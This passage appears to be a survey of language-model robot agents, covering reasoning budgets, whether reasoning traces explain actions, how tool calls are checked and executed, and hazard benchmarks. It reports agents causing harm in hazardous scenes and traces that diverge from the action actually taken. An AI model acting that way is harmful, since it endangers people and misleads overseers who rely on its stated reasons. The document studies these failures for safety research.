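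Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 with no reasoning, with the 20,000-token budget and on the highest adaptive setting. Opus 4.7's scores varied by at most 4 points across the same settings. Claude Mythos Preview's scores varied much more, from 40.2 on the lowest adaptive setting to 54.1 on the highest. The lowest adaptive setting did worse than all the others, including no reasoning, on almost every model that offered it, so it may account for much of Mythos Preview's range.

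In most of the study's other robot tests, extra reasoning had little effect on performance or made it worse. Berman and colleagues suspect that the reasoning interferes with quick, reactive movement.

*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when it tested skills separately, with reasoning on and off, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus in simulated rooms. Reasoning made the models better at describing what was in view and at planning a task from ready-made navigation commands, but worse at turning the camera to centre an object and at walking to within a metre of an object they could already see. In the table-setting example, `MovetoObject` handles the walking, so most of the model's remaining work is the kind that reasoning helped with.

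The budget can also be too small to be useful. Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. (This is a different Huang from the Inner Monologue study.) They told the model its budget in the prompt, and if it ran well over, the software ended its thinking and forced it to give an action. Success rates were as follows:

| Thinking tokens allowed per step | 30 | 100 | 300 | 450 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
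|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A standard ReAct agent with the model's thinking mode turned off completed 5% of tasks, slightly more than the agents that had to stop reasoning after 30 or 100 tokens. Reasoning that is cut off may therefore be worse than none. The numbers are too small to be sure, but this would fit the poor results of the lowest setting in the Anthropic study.

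The agent completed 6% of tasks with unlimited thinking and 9% with thinking capped at 512 tokens. Huang and colleagues describe this as overthinking. But a difference of three tasks in 100 could easily be chance, and the best result in the table came from the largest budget. The safer conclusion is that this model needed a few hundred tokens per step to make any progress, and that it performed poorly on cooking tasks with any budget.

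Outside robotics, more thinking can help a great deal. In *Sanzaru* (2026), where teams of agents had to coordinate their actions on a changing bomb, success rose from 20.4% without thinking to 59.7% with unlimited thinking. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller gain for an agent that uses websites. Its success rate rose from 24.3% with 256 tokens of thinking to a peak of 32.5% with 8,192, then fell to about 26% with 16,384. Robots probably gain less because so many of their errors concern where things are, which the model can't correct by thinking longer about the same picture. Long thinking also delays every action, which matters when a task has a three-minute limit.

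### Do traces explain what the agent does?

Yao and colleagues also saw ReAct's thoughts as useful because people could read them to understand the basis of a decision. Whether a trace describes the room accurately is a separate question from whether it gives the real cause of the action.

In the table-setting example, the model's last trace is that all the teacups are in order and the table is tidy. This is only the model's interpretation of its input, and it could write the same sentence with a cup lying on its side. Berman and colleagues saw errors like this on a physical four-legged robot. Older models sometimes wrote that the robot was getting nearer to a table as it walked away. In another run, Opus 4.6 wrote that a small bin was left of the centre mark and therefore out of the way, then walked the robot straight into it. The robot caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple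 of metres.

The trace about the bin was false, but it suggested that the model had seen the bin and misjudged its position. That error needs a different fix than failing to see the bin.

A detailed trace that ends in the right answer is also poor evidence that the agent looked in the right place. In *JRDB-AVR*, Cai, Ke and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,098 questions about crowded scenes filmed by a robot. The models had to choose which moments and directions to look at, then give an answer and mark the person it was about. Answer scores and evidence scores differed because models could answer correctly without having found the right person.

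Researchers can test whether a trace causes an action by changing only the trace. At the dining table, they might replace "the left-hand cup is out of line" with "the right-hand cup is out of line". If the model still picks up the left-hand cup, that sentence didn't determine which cup it chose.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) applies this test to a text agent that moves files, some of which are locked. With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for a version in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 cases. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in simple grid worlds, where actions followed reasoning taken from other decisions.

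Written reasoning can drive what a text agent does, but it is harder to tell which part of the reasoning has this effect. In the file study, editing only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked changed the agent's move in just one case, even though a person reading the trace would naturally take those statements to be the reason for the move.

For models that output robot movements directly, the link between reasoning and action seems weaker. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forces a robot model to act after only part of its reasoning and measures how much the movement differs from the one it makes after full reasoning. The difference was notably small when the model skipped reasoning altogether, probably because its developers had started from a model that could already act without it.

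In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. In 200 driving scenes, they compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Its predicted path often improved even where its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

The researchers then checked their own driving model for consistency. The model wrote a trace that described the scene, justified a manoeuvre and named it, then produced a path for the car. A second AI model judged whether each part agreed with the others. All the parts agreed in 27.7% of cases at first, 43.4% after training for accurate paths alone, and 61.4% after training that also rewarded consistency, though the added reward made the paths slightly less accurate. When the researchers edited a falling cyclist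 into one scene, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down, but it sped up instead.

Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help with such rare hazards. Their model gave a fitting explanation and a matching path in about five of 66 edited scenes (7.6%), against about three (4.6%) for the best existing model they tried. They note that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, since a model can choose an action in some other way and still write a matching explanation.

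*Do What You Say* (2025) defines the faithfulness gap for robots as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the movements. By that measure, a trace can look unfaithful because the gripper slipped. The harness can also cause a mismatch. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that was already at the garbage can when it wrote a command the game didn't allow. The harness replaced the command with `go to cabinet 1` and logged that as the agent's action. The agent therefore appeared to reason about one place and walk to another, although the model never chose the cabinet.

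## How does an API call become a physical action?

In the table-setting example, the model detects three untidy teacups and outputs `MoveandPickUp(BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C, which_hand=0)`. Before anything moves, the harness must read the call, check it, perhaps split it into smaller actions, and pass it to software that can move a body. The call can fail at any of these stages, and the model can respond sensibly only if the harness reports what went wrong.

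### The tool definition

In the function catalogue that Zhang and colleagues put in the system prompt, the entry for `MoveandPickUp` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "MoveandPickUp",
  "arguments": {
    "object": {"type": "string",
               "description": "an object_id from the current scene description"},
    "which_hand": {"type": "integer", "allowed": [0, 1]}
  },
  "preconditions": [
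    "object is in the current scene description",
    "object is small enough to carry in one hand",
    "the chosen hand is empty",
    "there is a clear path to object"
  ],
  "effects": [
    "the body is next to where object was",
    "object is in the chosen hand",
    "object is no longer on its previous surface"
  ]
}
```

The name and arguments make up the schema, which fixes the form of a valid call. The preconditions are facts that must hold for the call to work, and the effects are facts that should hold afterwards. If s is the set of facts that are true before the call, the expected set afterwards is

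s′ = (s − D) ∪ A

where D contains the facts that the call makes false and A contains those it makes true. For the teacup, D includes "hand 0 is empty" and "the cup is on the table", and A includes "the cup is in hand 0". The model can use this to plan ahead. Putting a cup down requires a cup in the hand, and `MoveandPickUp` provides one.

An action's listed effects are only predictions, since a cup can slip. *EmbodiExp* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attaches similar conditions to advice from an agent's past tasks, and its agent counts an outcome as achieved only when new observations support it. Because a physical tool can fail even when its preconditions hold, Wang and colleagues' Thea harness also includes in each tool's description how the underlying policy tends to behave and what to try if it fails.

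### Reading the call

In the simulated home, the harness has to find the JSON array in the model's ordinary output and parse it into a function name and a set of values. A single missing quotation mark can make the whole array unreadable.

Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning*, use labelled lines instead:

```text
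Action: pick_object
Action Input: 011_banana
```

Plain-text calls work with any model that can follow the format, but the format doesn't make the model stop after one call. The model may keep going and make up the result, so harnesses often cut off generation at the label that introduces the result. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui et al., 2026), which presents a framework for controlling a robot arm, reports a similar problem with the small model Mistral-7B, which often wrote a whole plan and its final answer at once instead of a single action.

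Many newer models have function calling built in. The developer supplies the tool definitions in a separate field, and the model returns each call as structured data, separate from its prose. In Thea, every call has an ID, a function name and arguments, and every result includes the ID of its call. The harness no longer has to search the model's text for a call, but it still has to check the call's contents.

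Small models can struggle with function calling. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues tested six models with up to eight billion parameters on 54 pick-and-place instructions. One didn't support function calling, and of the other five, only Qwen3-8B fully solved any task that way. When the same models wrote Python code instead, four of the six fully solved at least ten tasks. The format may not be the only reason for the difference, because function calling also required the models to make many calls in a row, each using the results of the last.

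### Checking the call

The harness first checks that the function exists, that every required argument is present, and that each value has the right type and falls within the allowed range. Thea's `move_base` tool, for example, accepts distances from 0.03 to 0.80 metres and turns from 3 to 30 degrees.

An invented identifier can pass this check. `BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3D` is a valid string, but no cup in the room has that identifier, so the harness also has to look it up in the current object list.

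The next step is to check the action's preconditions. Listing them in the prompt doesn't enforce them, because a model that misreads the scene may still try to pick up a cup while its hand is full. A simulator can test most preconditions exactly. A physical robot can usually sense whether its gripper has closed on something, but it has to estimate whether a cup is within reach.

### Moving the body

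The system expands the macro-action `MoveandPickUp` into `MovetoObject(BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C)` and then `PickUp(BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C, which_hand=0)`. The pickup can fail after the move has succeeded, and the model could not determine from a message that said only "failed" whether the body had reached the mug.

The harness sends each primitive to a motion planner or a policy. In ALRM, the primitive goes to a server that uses MoveIt to plan arm movements and ROS to pass messages between the robot's programs, so the language model doesn't have to write ROS commands.

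To reach the cup, the planner has to find joint angles that put the gripper in the right place. For a simplified arm with two links of length l₁ and l₂ that moves in a plane, the angle θ at the elbow depends on the distance d from the shoulder to the cup:

cos θ = (d² − l₁² − l₂²) / (2 · l₁ · l₂)

With two 30 cm links and a cup 50 cm away, cos θ is about 0.39, so the elbow bends by about 67°. At 70 cm, the formula gives 1.72. No angle has a cosine greater than 1, so the cup is out of reach, and the planner can report this before the arm moves. A real arm has more joints and must avoid obstacles, so a planner can fail even when the cup is close enough.

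Thea's `pick_up` tool can use either generated programs or trained policies. A trained policy usually gives no warning when the cup is out of reach. It outputs movements anyway, so a separate component has to detect the failure.

Źróbek and colleagues found that the failures on a physical Tiago robot came from these later stages, specifically from MoveIt and from errors in the camera's estimated position. The model produced correct plans for picking up a mustard bottle, an apple and a can of spam among other objects. In one trial, the robot bumped into another object on its way to the apple. The tests covered only picking, so they don't show how the system would handle placing.

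### What the model should get back

The messages below are illustrations for the teacup call.

| Stage | What went wrong | Result message |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A quotation mark is missing | "Could not read the call: missing quotation mark after the object identifier. Nothing was executed." |
| Schema and lookup | The model invented an identifier | "`BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3D` not found. Cups in the current list: `BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C`, `BP_Cup_Mug_X1`, `BP_Cup_Mug_X2`." |
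| Preconditions | The hand is full | "Hand 0 is holding `BP_Cup_Mug_X1`. Put it down first or use hand 1." |
| Motion planning | The cup is out of reach | "The cup is 70 cm away and the arm reaches 60 cm. The arm did not move. Move closer." |
| Execution | The body arrived but the grasp failed | "Reached the table. The grasp failed and hand 0 is empty." |

Real messages tend to be shorter. For instance, ALRM returns "Object orange not found", and the model can then call `get_objects` to see what is there.

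A success message also does not guarantee that the action succeeded. In simulated tests by Źróbek and colleagues, a stand-in function returned messages such as "You have picked up 011_banana" without moving an arm. That is fine for testing plans, but on a physical robot the same message would be false whenever the banana slipped.

All of Thea's tools return results in the same format. A successful call returns `"success": true` and whatever values the tool provides. A failed call returns `"success": false` and a reason, such as the robot being too far from the target to grasp it. A failure never raises an exception, so the loop keeps running and the model can choose what to do next.

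### Advice and enforcement

Wang and colleagues divide Thea's rules by whether the model can be relied on to follow them. Preconditions such as "gripper empty" go into the tool's description, which the model reads but can ignore. Rules that the model must not be able to break go into hooks, pieces of code that run automatically before or after a call. A hook that runs before a call can change or block it, and a blocked call is reported to the model as an ordinary failure. After each manipulation, another hook starts a separate check of whether the manipulation worked.

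The main safety hook controls movements of the robot's base. The obstacle distances that the model reads before each decision can go out of date if someone walks past while it is thinking, so the hook takes a fresh reading just before the robot moves. If the model asks for a distance d and the new reading allows at most d_max, the robot moves

min(d, d_max)

If the model requests a move of 0.80 metres but only 0.35 metres are clear, the hook shortens the move to 0.35 metres. The harness should then report the shorter distance to the model, which may otherwise continue as if the robot had arrived. If no direction is clear, the hook blocks navigation.

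This filter works even if the model has misjudged the space or ignored the readings, but it covers only the base, so it can't stop the arm from knocking over a glass. Wang and colleagues list force limits and safety around people among the problems they haven't solved.

### Waiting for an action to finish

A blocking call returns only when its action has ended. For example, Thea's `query_user` blocks until the user answers, while `notify_user` sends a message and returns at once. Blocking calls are simple because the next observation always comes after the action. But if someone takes the cup while the virtual girl is walking towards it, the model can't respond until a blocking `MoveandPickUp` returns. A call that never finishes would also hold up the whole episode unless the harness set a time limit.

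Alternatively, the call can immediately return an identifier for the running action, such as `run_17`, which the harness can use to check on the action or stop it. Thea's `pick_up` returns one, and an evaluator then follows the run. In this initial response, `"success": true` means only that the action has started. If the model treats it as confirmation that the robot is holding the cup, it might try to put the cup down too early.

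If an API call returns before its physical action finishes, a robot could drive to the kitchen while its camera searches for plates, but it could also start two actions that need the same arm. Thea avoids this conflict by running physical actions one at a time, and its system prompt instructs the model to wait for the current tool to finish before choosing another.

### One call or a batch

Wang and colleagues limit Thea to one call per turn because they consider the results of physical actions hard to predict. This limit slows the robot down. In one logged run, it needed 13 turns to bring a bottle of orange juice to a desk, and in eight of them it moved its base, sometimes by as little as 3 centimetres.

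A batch saves time by letting the model send several calls in one response:

1. `MoveandPickUp(BP_Cup_Mug_C2A3C, which_hand=0)`
2. `MovetoObject(left_seat)`
3. `PutDown(which_hand=0)`

Suppose hand 0 already holds a different cup. The first call fails because the hand is full. If the harness runs the remaining calls anyway, the girl walks to the seat and puts down the wrong cup. The last two calls succeed, so a model given only the final result would treat the batch as successful.

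The safest response is to stop at the first failure and report which calls ran, which failed and which the harness skipped. Checking preconditions again before each call isn't always enough. In this example, hand 0 contains a cup, so `PutDown` passes the check. If `PutDown` also required the cup's identifier, the harness could catch the mistake.

Calls that only read information are safer to batch. Requesting photographs of three cups changes nothing in the room, and one missing photograph doesn't affect the other two.

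ALRM compares the two approaches on its 54 instructions, such as picking up a lemon and a peach and putting them in the trash. A planning agent splits each instruction into subtasks. A second agent carries out each subtask, either with one tool call at a time or with a Python program that runs from start to finish. The table shows how many instructions each model fully solved and its average time per instruction.

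| Model | Solved, one call at a time | Solved, program | Seconds, one call at a time | Seconds, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 47 | 46 | 83 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 25 | 117 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38 | 37 | 162 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 38 | 44 | 114 | 146 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0 | 37 | 161 | 25 |

With Claude and DeepSeek, writing programs was more than twice as fast as making one call at a time and solved almost as many tasks. Gemini solved 15 fewer tasks with programs. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues note that an error anywhere in the code can make a whole subtask fail, whereas an agent that makes one call at a time can correct a wrong object name and continue.

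These results probably understate the risk of a batch. To save time, the researchers used a test environment that treated every correctly formatted movement as successful, so no grasp ever failed. The comparison therefore measures mistakes in writing calls and code, but not what happens when a program keeps running after a failed grasp.

Sending a batch of calls is riskier when the agent could learn more between them. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a text-only safety benchmark, had models write complete plans in advance. In early trials, letting them act one step at a time made no significant difference. Each model had an exact description of the home from the start, so it had little left to find out. A robot that can't see inside a closed drawer has more to gain from looking between steps.

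### Do permitted calls stay safe?

Zhang and colleagues write that their format limits the agent to "a safe, finite tool space". A fixed list of functions rules out some dangers, such as the model sending arbitrary commands to a motor or calling a function that doesn't exist. But a call that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another, and earlier calls can change the situation.

Two API calls that are harmless separately can cause damage in sequence. An agent can safely put a metal spoon in a microwave that is off, or turn on a microwave that contains only food. But if it puts the spoon in and then turns the microwave on, the microwave runs with metal inside. Both calls satisfy their schemas and preconditions, because preconditions cover what a call needs to work, not what it might damage.

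Developers also cannot test every combination of calls. If 20 functions each apply to 50 objects, developers would have 1,000 possible calls and a million pairs of calls to test, and each pair may have different results in different rooms.

CAPSafe measures how often this kind of problem occurs. It has 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. Every task has at least one safe solution. The simulator enforces preconditions, so an agent has to open a cabinet before putting something inside. Just before each action runs, a separate safety checker compares it with the current state of the home, and the checker inspects the home again at the end.

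Without safety guidance, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the tasks but only 36% safely. With safe examples, written guidelines and a chance to revise its plan, it completed 78% safely, while every other model stayed below 65%. In a separate test with a general safety reminder, it recognised 99% of unsafe actions shown one at a time. Farag and colleagues count mild problems such as an open cabinet as hazards, so an unsafe result doesn't always mean serious danger. But their models had perfect information about the home, which a robot wouldn't have.

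*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that had to spot hazards in camera images. Its benchmark, LBJ-Bench, has 91 hazardous scenes on a simulated tabletop and 12 harmless ones for comparison. In each hazardous scene, following the instruction causes harm, so the agent should refuse. In one, the instruction is to close a microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. The agent can use only a small set of commands, including ones to pick, place, move, open the gripper and `refuse`. It can send up to three commands at a time and has 20 turns. The benchmark then uses the simulator's record of where everything is to decide whether harm occurred.

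Chang and colleagues also showed each model the same scenes and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table gives results for five of the 12 models, as percentages.

| Model | Judged the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Failed without causing harm | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 |
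| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 |

Across all 12 models, agents caused harm in 37.4% of hazardous episodes, although every command they used was on the permitted list. Some of the gap between judging and acting is expected, because a question about risk draws attention to danger and the robot's instructions didn't mention safety. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's written thoughts never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. Asking models to reason before acting barely changed the harm rate, but reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered it to 30.4%.

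More specific instructions can help further. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 161 household scenarios with safety conditions such as turning off the stove after use. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. When the prompt listed the exact safety conditions for each task, GPT-4o completed 67.5% safely.

A harness could also enforce some of these conditions with hooks. For example, it could block a command to turn on a microwave that contains metal. But someone has to think of the rule in advance, and the robot has to tell a metal spoon from a plastic one. Some hazards are also harder to capture in a rule about one appliance. The agents in LBJ-Bench did worst on poisoning, causing harm in 61.1% of those episodes, often through ordinary actions such as placing a closed bottle of medicine within a baby's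 reach.

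## How much work should one API call do?

With `MoveandPickUp`, the model only has to name a cup and a hand. Zhang and colleagues could instead have made the model set every joint, or given it one command that tidies the whole table. A command that does more work gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, but it also makes the model less able to do things the designer didn't plan for.

### From motor torques to programs

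The table arranges the usual options from the least work per call to the most.

| What the model sends | Teacup example | What the model must get right | What the layer below handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A turning force for each joint, many times a second | Weight, balance, timing and contact | Only the response of the motors |
| Gripper positions | Move the gripper down 8 cm, then close it | Where the cup is, the angle of approach, a clear path | Joint angles and torques |
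| Named skills | `PickUp(cup_2)` | Which cup, in what order, and whether the skill can work now | The path and the grasp |
| Sentences for a VLA | "Pick up the white cup by its handle" | Wording the VLA can follow, and when to change it | Looking at the scene and choosing movements |
| Programs | Python code that moves each cup in turn and checks the hand | The logic, including what to do when a step fails | Running loops and checks without another model call |

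Programs come last because one program can bundle many commands, but it can call anything else in the table, from torques to a VLA.

Torques are hard because the right number keeps changing. To hold a mass m still at the end of a straight arm of length l, raised at an angle θ above the horizontal, the shoulder motor must supply

τ = m · g · l · cos θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram cup on a 50 cm arm needs about 1.5 newton-metres when the arm is level and half that at 60°, plus enough to hold up the arm itself. Most robots have a controller that does this work. It takes a target angle for each joint and recalculates the torque many times a second, pushing harder the further the joint has to go.

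The model could send those target angles, but a camera image that shows where a cup is doesn't show how far the elbow should bend to reach it. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra did worse when specifying joint angles than when specifying gripper movements.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, give the exact form of a gripper command for a two-armed robot. For each arm, Astra supplies a movement Δp in metres, a rotation Δq, a gripper opening between 0 and 1, and a limit on the number of control steps. The target position and orientation are

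p_goal = p_start + Δp,  q_goal = Δq ⊗ q_start

where q is a quaternion, a set of four numbers that encodes an orientation, and ⊗ combines two rotations. Suppose the gripper is above a cup and has to come down 8 cm while making a quarter-turn to line up with the handle. If the third axis points up, Astra would write Δp = (0, 0, −0.08) and Δq = (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71).

The controller moves both arms towards their targets in small increments. It checks each increment against the joint limits and rejects it for both arms if either arm's command is invalid. These checks don't guarantee that the arm will avoid the other cups or that the fingers will close on the handle.

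A named skill handles those problems, but it also determines how they are solved. If `PickUp` always grasps from above, the model cannot specify a grasp by the handle. It can do so in a written instruction to a VLA, but this only works if the VLA has learned what "by its handle" means.

Programs are the oldest of these options after SayCan's skills. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang and colleagues at Google gave a language model an instruction as a comment and had it write Python underneath. If the program called a function that didn't exist, the system prompted the model to write that function too. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) points out that engineers had to write the underlying commands by hand for each robot. Some of those commands did much of the job. Fu and colleagues cite `stack_objs_in_order()`, which leaves the model little to do in a stacking task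 except list the objects.

### The same models at different levels

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman et al., July 2026) compared levels of control across several bodies and also varied how much the models reasoned. The simplest bodies were toys, such as a pendulum to balance and a pair of pinball flippers. The others were a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm fixed to a base. Depending on the test, a model set the forces or movements directly, wrote a Python controller, sent commands to a trained policy, or trained its own policy by reinforcement learning.

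Legged robots were very difficult to control without a trained policy. When setting the motors directly, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview all wrote Python controllers that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to demonstrate stability. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor. The simulator paused while the models were thinking, which made these tasks easier than they would be in real time.

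When a trained policy moved the legs, models could complete simple navigation tasks. They still did badly when they had to track the robot's position, and none could guide the physical robot around a loop of office corridors.

The arm test used 40 kitchen-like tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models moved the gripper directly, with seven numbers per command. After each movement they received images and force readings, but no object coordinates. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5% over 200 trials per model, and Mythos Preview had the highest. Newer models often reached and touched the right object before something went wrong.

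Much of the difficulty seems to have been in locating objects. The researchers added a cursor that the model could place on the gripper camera's image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. The model still issued the same kind of gripper command, but it no longer had to estimate distances from the image.

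### Replacing ready-made commands with their components

Fu and colleagues also used CaP-X to test how much a good set of commands contributes. The 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, attempted the same seven tasks as in the feedback comparison, but each wrote one program and had no chance to revise it. There were four versions:

1. Ready-made commands, with exact object positions from the simulator
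2. The same commands, with positions estimated from camera data
3. The components of those commands, with examples of how to use them
4. The same components, with only their definitions

The components include `sam3_text_prompt()`, which finds an object in an image from a written description, and `solve_ik()`, which calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in a given place. To lift a red cube with only these components, Gemini 3 Pro had to write a block of code to do what one ready-made command did.

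Average success fell with every change from the first version to the fourth. Crashed programs account for only part of the fall. Only the change from the second version to the third replaced the ready-made commands; the others removed exact positions or examples. That change also added examples, which should have helped, so losing the ready-made commands probably lowered success by more than the measured drop.

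Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote programs from the same commands and averaged 88.5%. No model working from bare components matched them. The comparison favored the people, who could test and debug their programs before the scored runs, while the models had one try.

When Fu and colleagues gave the models several turns, written descriptions of what had changed, and examples, programs made from components did better than single-attempt programs made from ready-made commands. They could also match multi-turn programs that used ready-made commands with the same feedback. Feedback can therefore make up for less convenient commands. Components also allow behaviour that ready-made commands rule out, such as trying another way to find an object when the first search fails.

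### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The models in both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at moving a gripper. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 76.0% of tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, with no trained policy underneath. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra solved nearly every task in several variants of LIBERO, where earlier models had reached at most 5.5%. Astra had more help, though, because it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

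Direct control still fails when a task needs precision. According to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, where the gripper has to move and rotate together along a particular path, Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time. On physical robots it succeeded 40% of the time, doing well at basic picking and placing but failing some constrained tasks completely.

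Performance also gets worse as commands get closer to direct joint control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026), Astra set the finger joints of a robot hand to keep a cylinder turning at a target rate. It kept the rate within tolerance 0.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained for that task. Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but hardly turned it, because turning it requires some fingers to let go while others take the weight.

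In the Galbot team's walking test, Astra planned the motion of a humanoid's whole body in half-second pieces, each with 1,625 numbers that had to be consistent with one another. A trained controller then tried to follow the plan. None of the five attempts reached the end of the course, which a specialised motion generator completed in about 13 seconds. So a trained controller isn't enough if the model still has to specify every joint.

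### The Toloka test

A test by the company Toloka seems to show that direct control works better than ready-made motions. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, connected Astra to a physical two-armed robot and tested it on two tasks, with 20 scenes each. In the simpler task, the robot puts the only object into the only container. In the harder one, it picks a named object from three and puts it in the correct one of two containers.

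Astra succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes when it controlled the robot directly from what it saw, but in only 25% of the simpler scenes when it chose from a list of predefined motions. Toropov also tried Jev, a classifier model, which succeeded in none.

These conditions were not comparable, because the scenes differed and Astra chose its predefined motions from text descriptions, without the visual control loop it had in the other condition. Direct control would probably still do better in a fair rerun, since it faced the harder scenes. But we can't tell from the 25% whether the motions were too crude or the text left out what Astra needed to choose between them. An agent like the one at the dining table, which gets images as well as a list of commands, might do much better.

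Toropov's other comparison is more informative because it uses the same scenes. Astra wrote a conventional control program in advance. The program detected objects, built a 3D model of the scene and planned the arm's path. It succeeded in 60% of the simpler scenes and 30% of the harder ones, completing six of the harder scenes compared with 18 for direct control. The program was good at identifying the right object, but failed almost every time on awkward shapes such as clamps. Toropov attributes this to the need to anticipate every case before the program runs. Direct control could adjust as it went, and cost about $5 per episode.

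### Programs that can change during the task

The disadvantage that Toropov found does not necessarily apply to programs written during a task. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026), Astra writes a short piece of code, reads what it printed, and then writes the next piece. The paper compares this approach with ordinary tool calls on 700 simulated tasks. Both agents used Astra and the same underlying commands, some of which ran a VLA.

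The agent that wrote code succeeded on 71.7% of tasks, compared with 63.1% for the agent that made tool calls. On tasks that both solved, the code-writing agent averaged 8.7 model calls, compared with 17.0 for the tool-calling agent. In one case, a single piece of code calculated how high to hold a bowl, lowered it, released it, and requested an image only if the task was still unfinished. The tool-calling agent needed four calls to do the same work.

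This is better evidence for programs than the ALRM comparison, in which no movement could fail. Here a grasp could fail, and the code could check for that and try again. However, the size of the gain depends partly on the rules, which limited each agent's model calls but not its movements. A program with built-in retries could therefore make more attempts with the same number of calls.

On RoboDojo, a harder benchmark for two-armed robots, Si and colleagues gave Astra a small library of geometric commands and no VLA. Astra succeeded on 51.6% of tasks, 2.3 times its rate when it controlled the gripper directly. So, at least on these tasks, even a model that can place a gripper does better when code handles the geometry.

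### Supervising a trained policy

A VLA can supply skilled movements, but the language model above it still has to avoid changing them unnecessarily. Berman and colleagues paired their language models with a VLA called MolmoAct on the 40 LIBERO tasks. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Every language model did much better supervising MolmoAct than moving the gripper itself, but worse than MolmoAct did with no supervisor. Mythos Preview was stronger than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in most of the other tests, but it trailed them here because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

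A short calculation shows why supervision can hurt. Suppose the VLA succeeds with probability p on its own. The supervisor spoils a fraction b of the episodes that would have succeeded, and rescues a fraction r of those that would have failed. Together they succeed with probability

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

so supervision helps only if (1 − p)r is greater than pb. If the VLA succeeds 90% of the time and the supervisor spoils a tenth of those successes, it has to rescue 90% of the failures just to break even. If the VLA never succeeds, any rescue is a gain.

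Berman and colleagues also tried three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 now did better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share. Older models such as Opus 4 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as on the familiar tasks, which suggests that they weren't judging the proposals. With 36 trials per model, the exact rates are uncertain.

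The Galbot team also found that results with Astra and π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, depended on the task. RoboLab consists mainly of one-armed pick-and-place tasks, and RoboCasa consists mainly of kitchen tasks for an arm on a moving base. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks π0.5 had trained on | 16 | 26 | 48 |
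| RoboLab, ten tasks new to π0.5 | 36 | 98 | 92 |
| RoboCasa, five single-step tasks in π0.5's training | 52 | 28 | 52 |
| RoboCasa, five multi-step tasks in its training | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| RoboCasa, five multi-step tasks outside its training | 4 | 56 | 36 |

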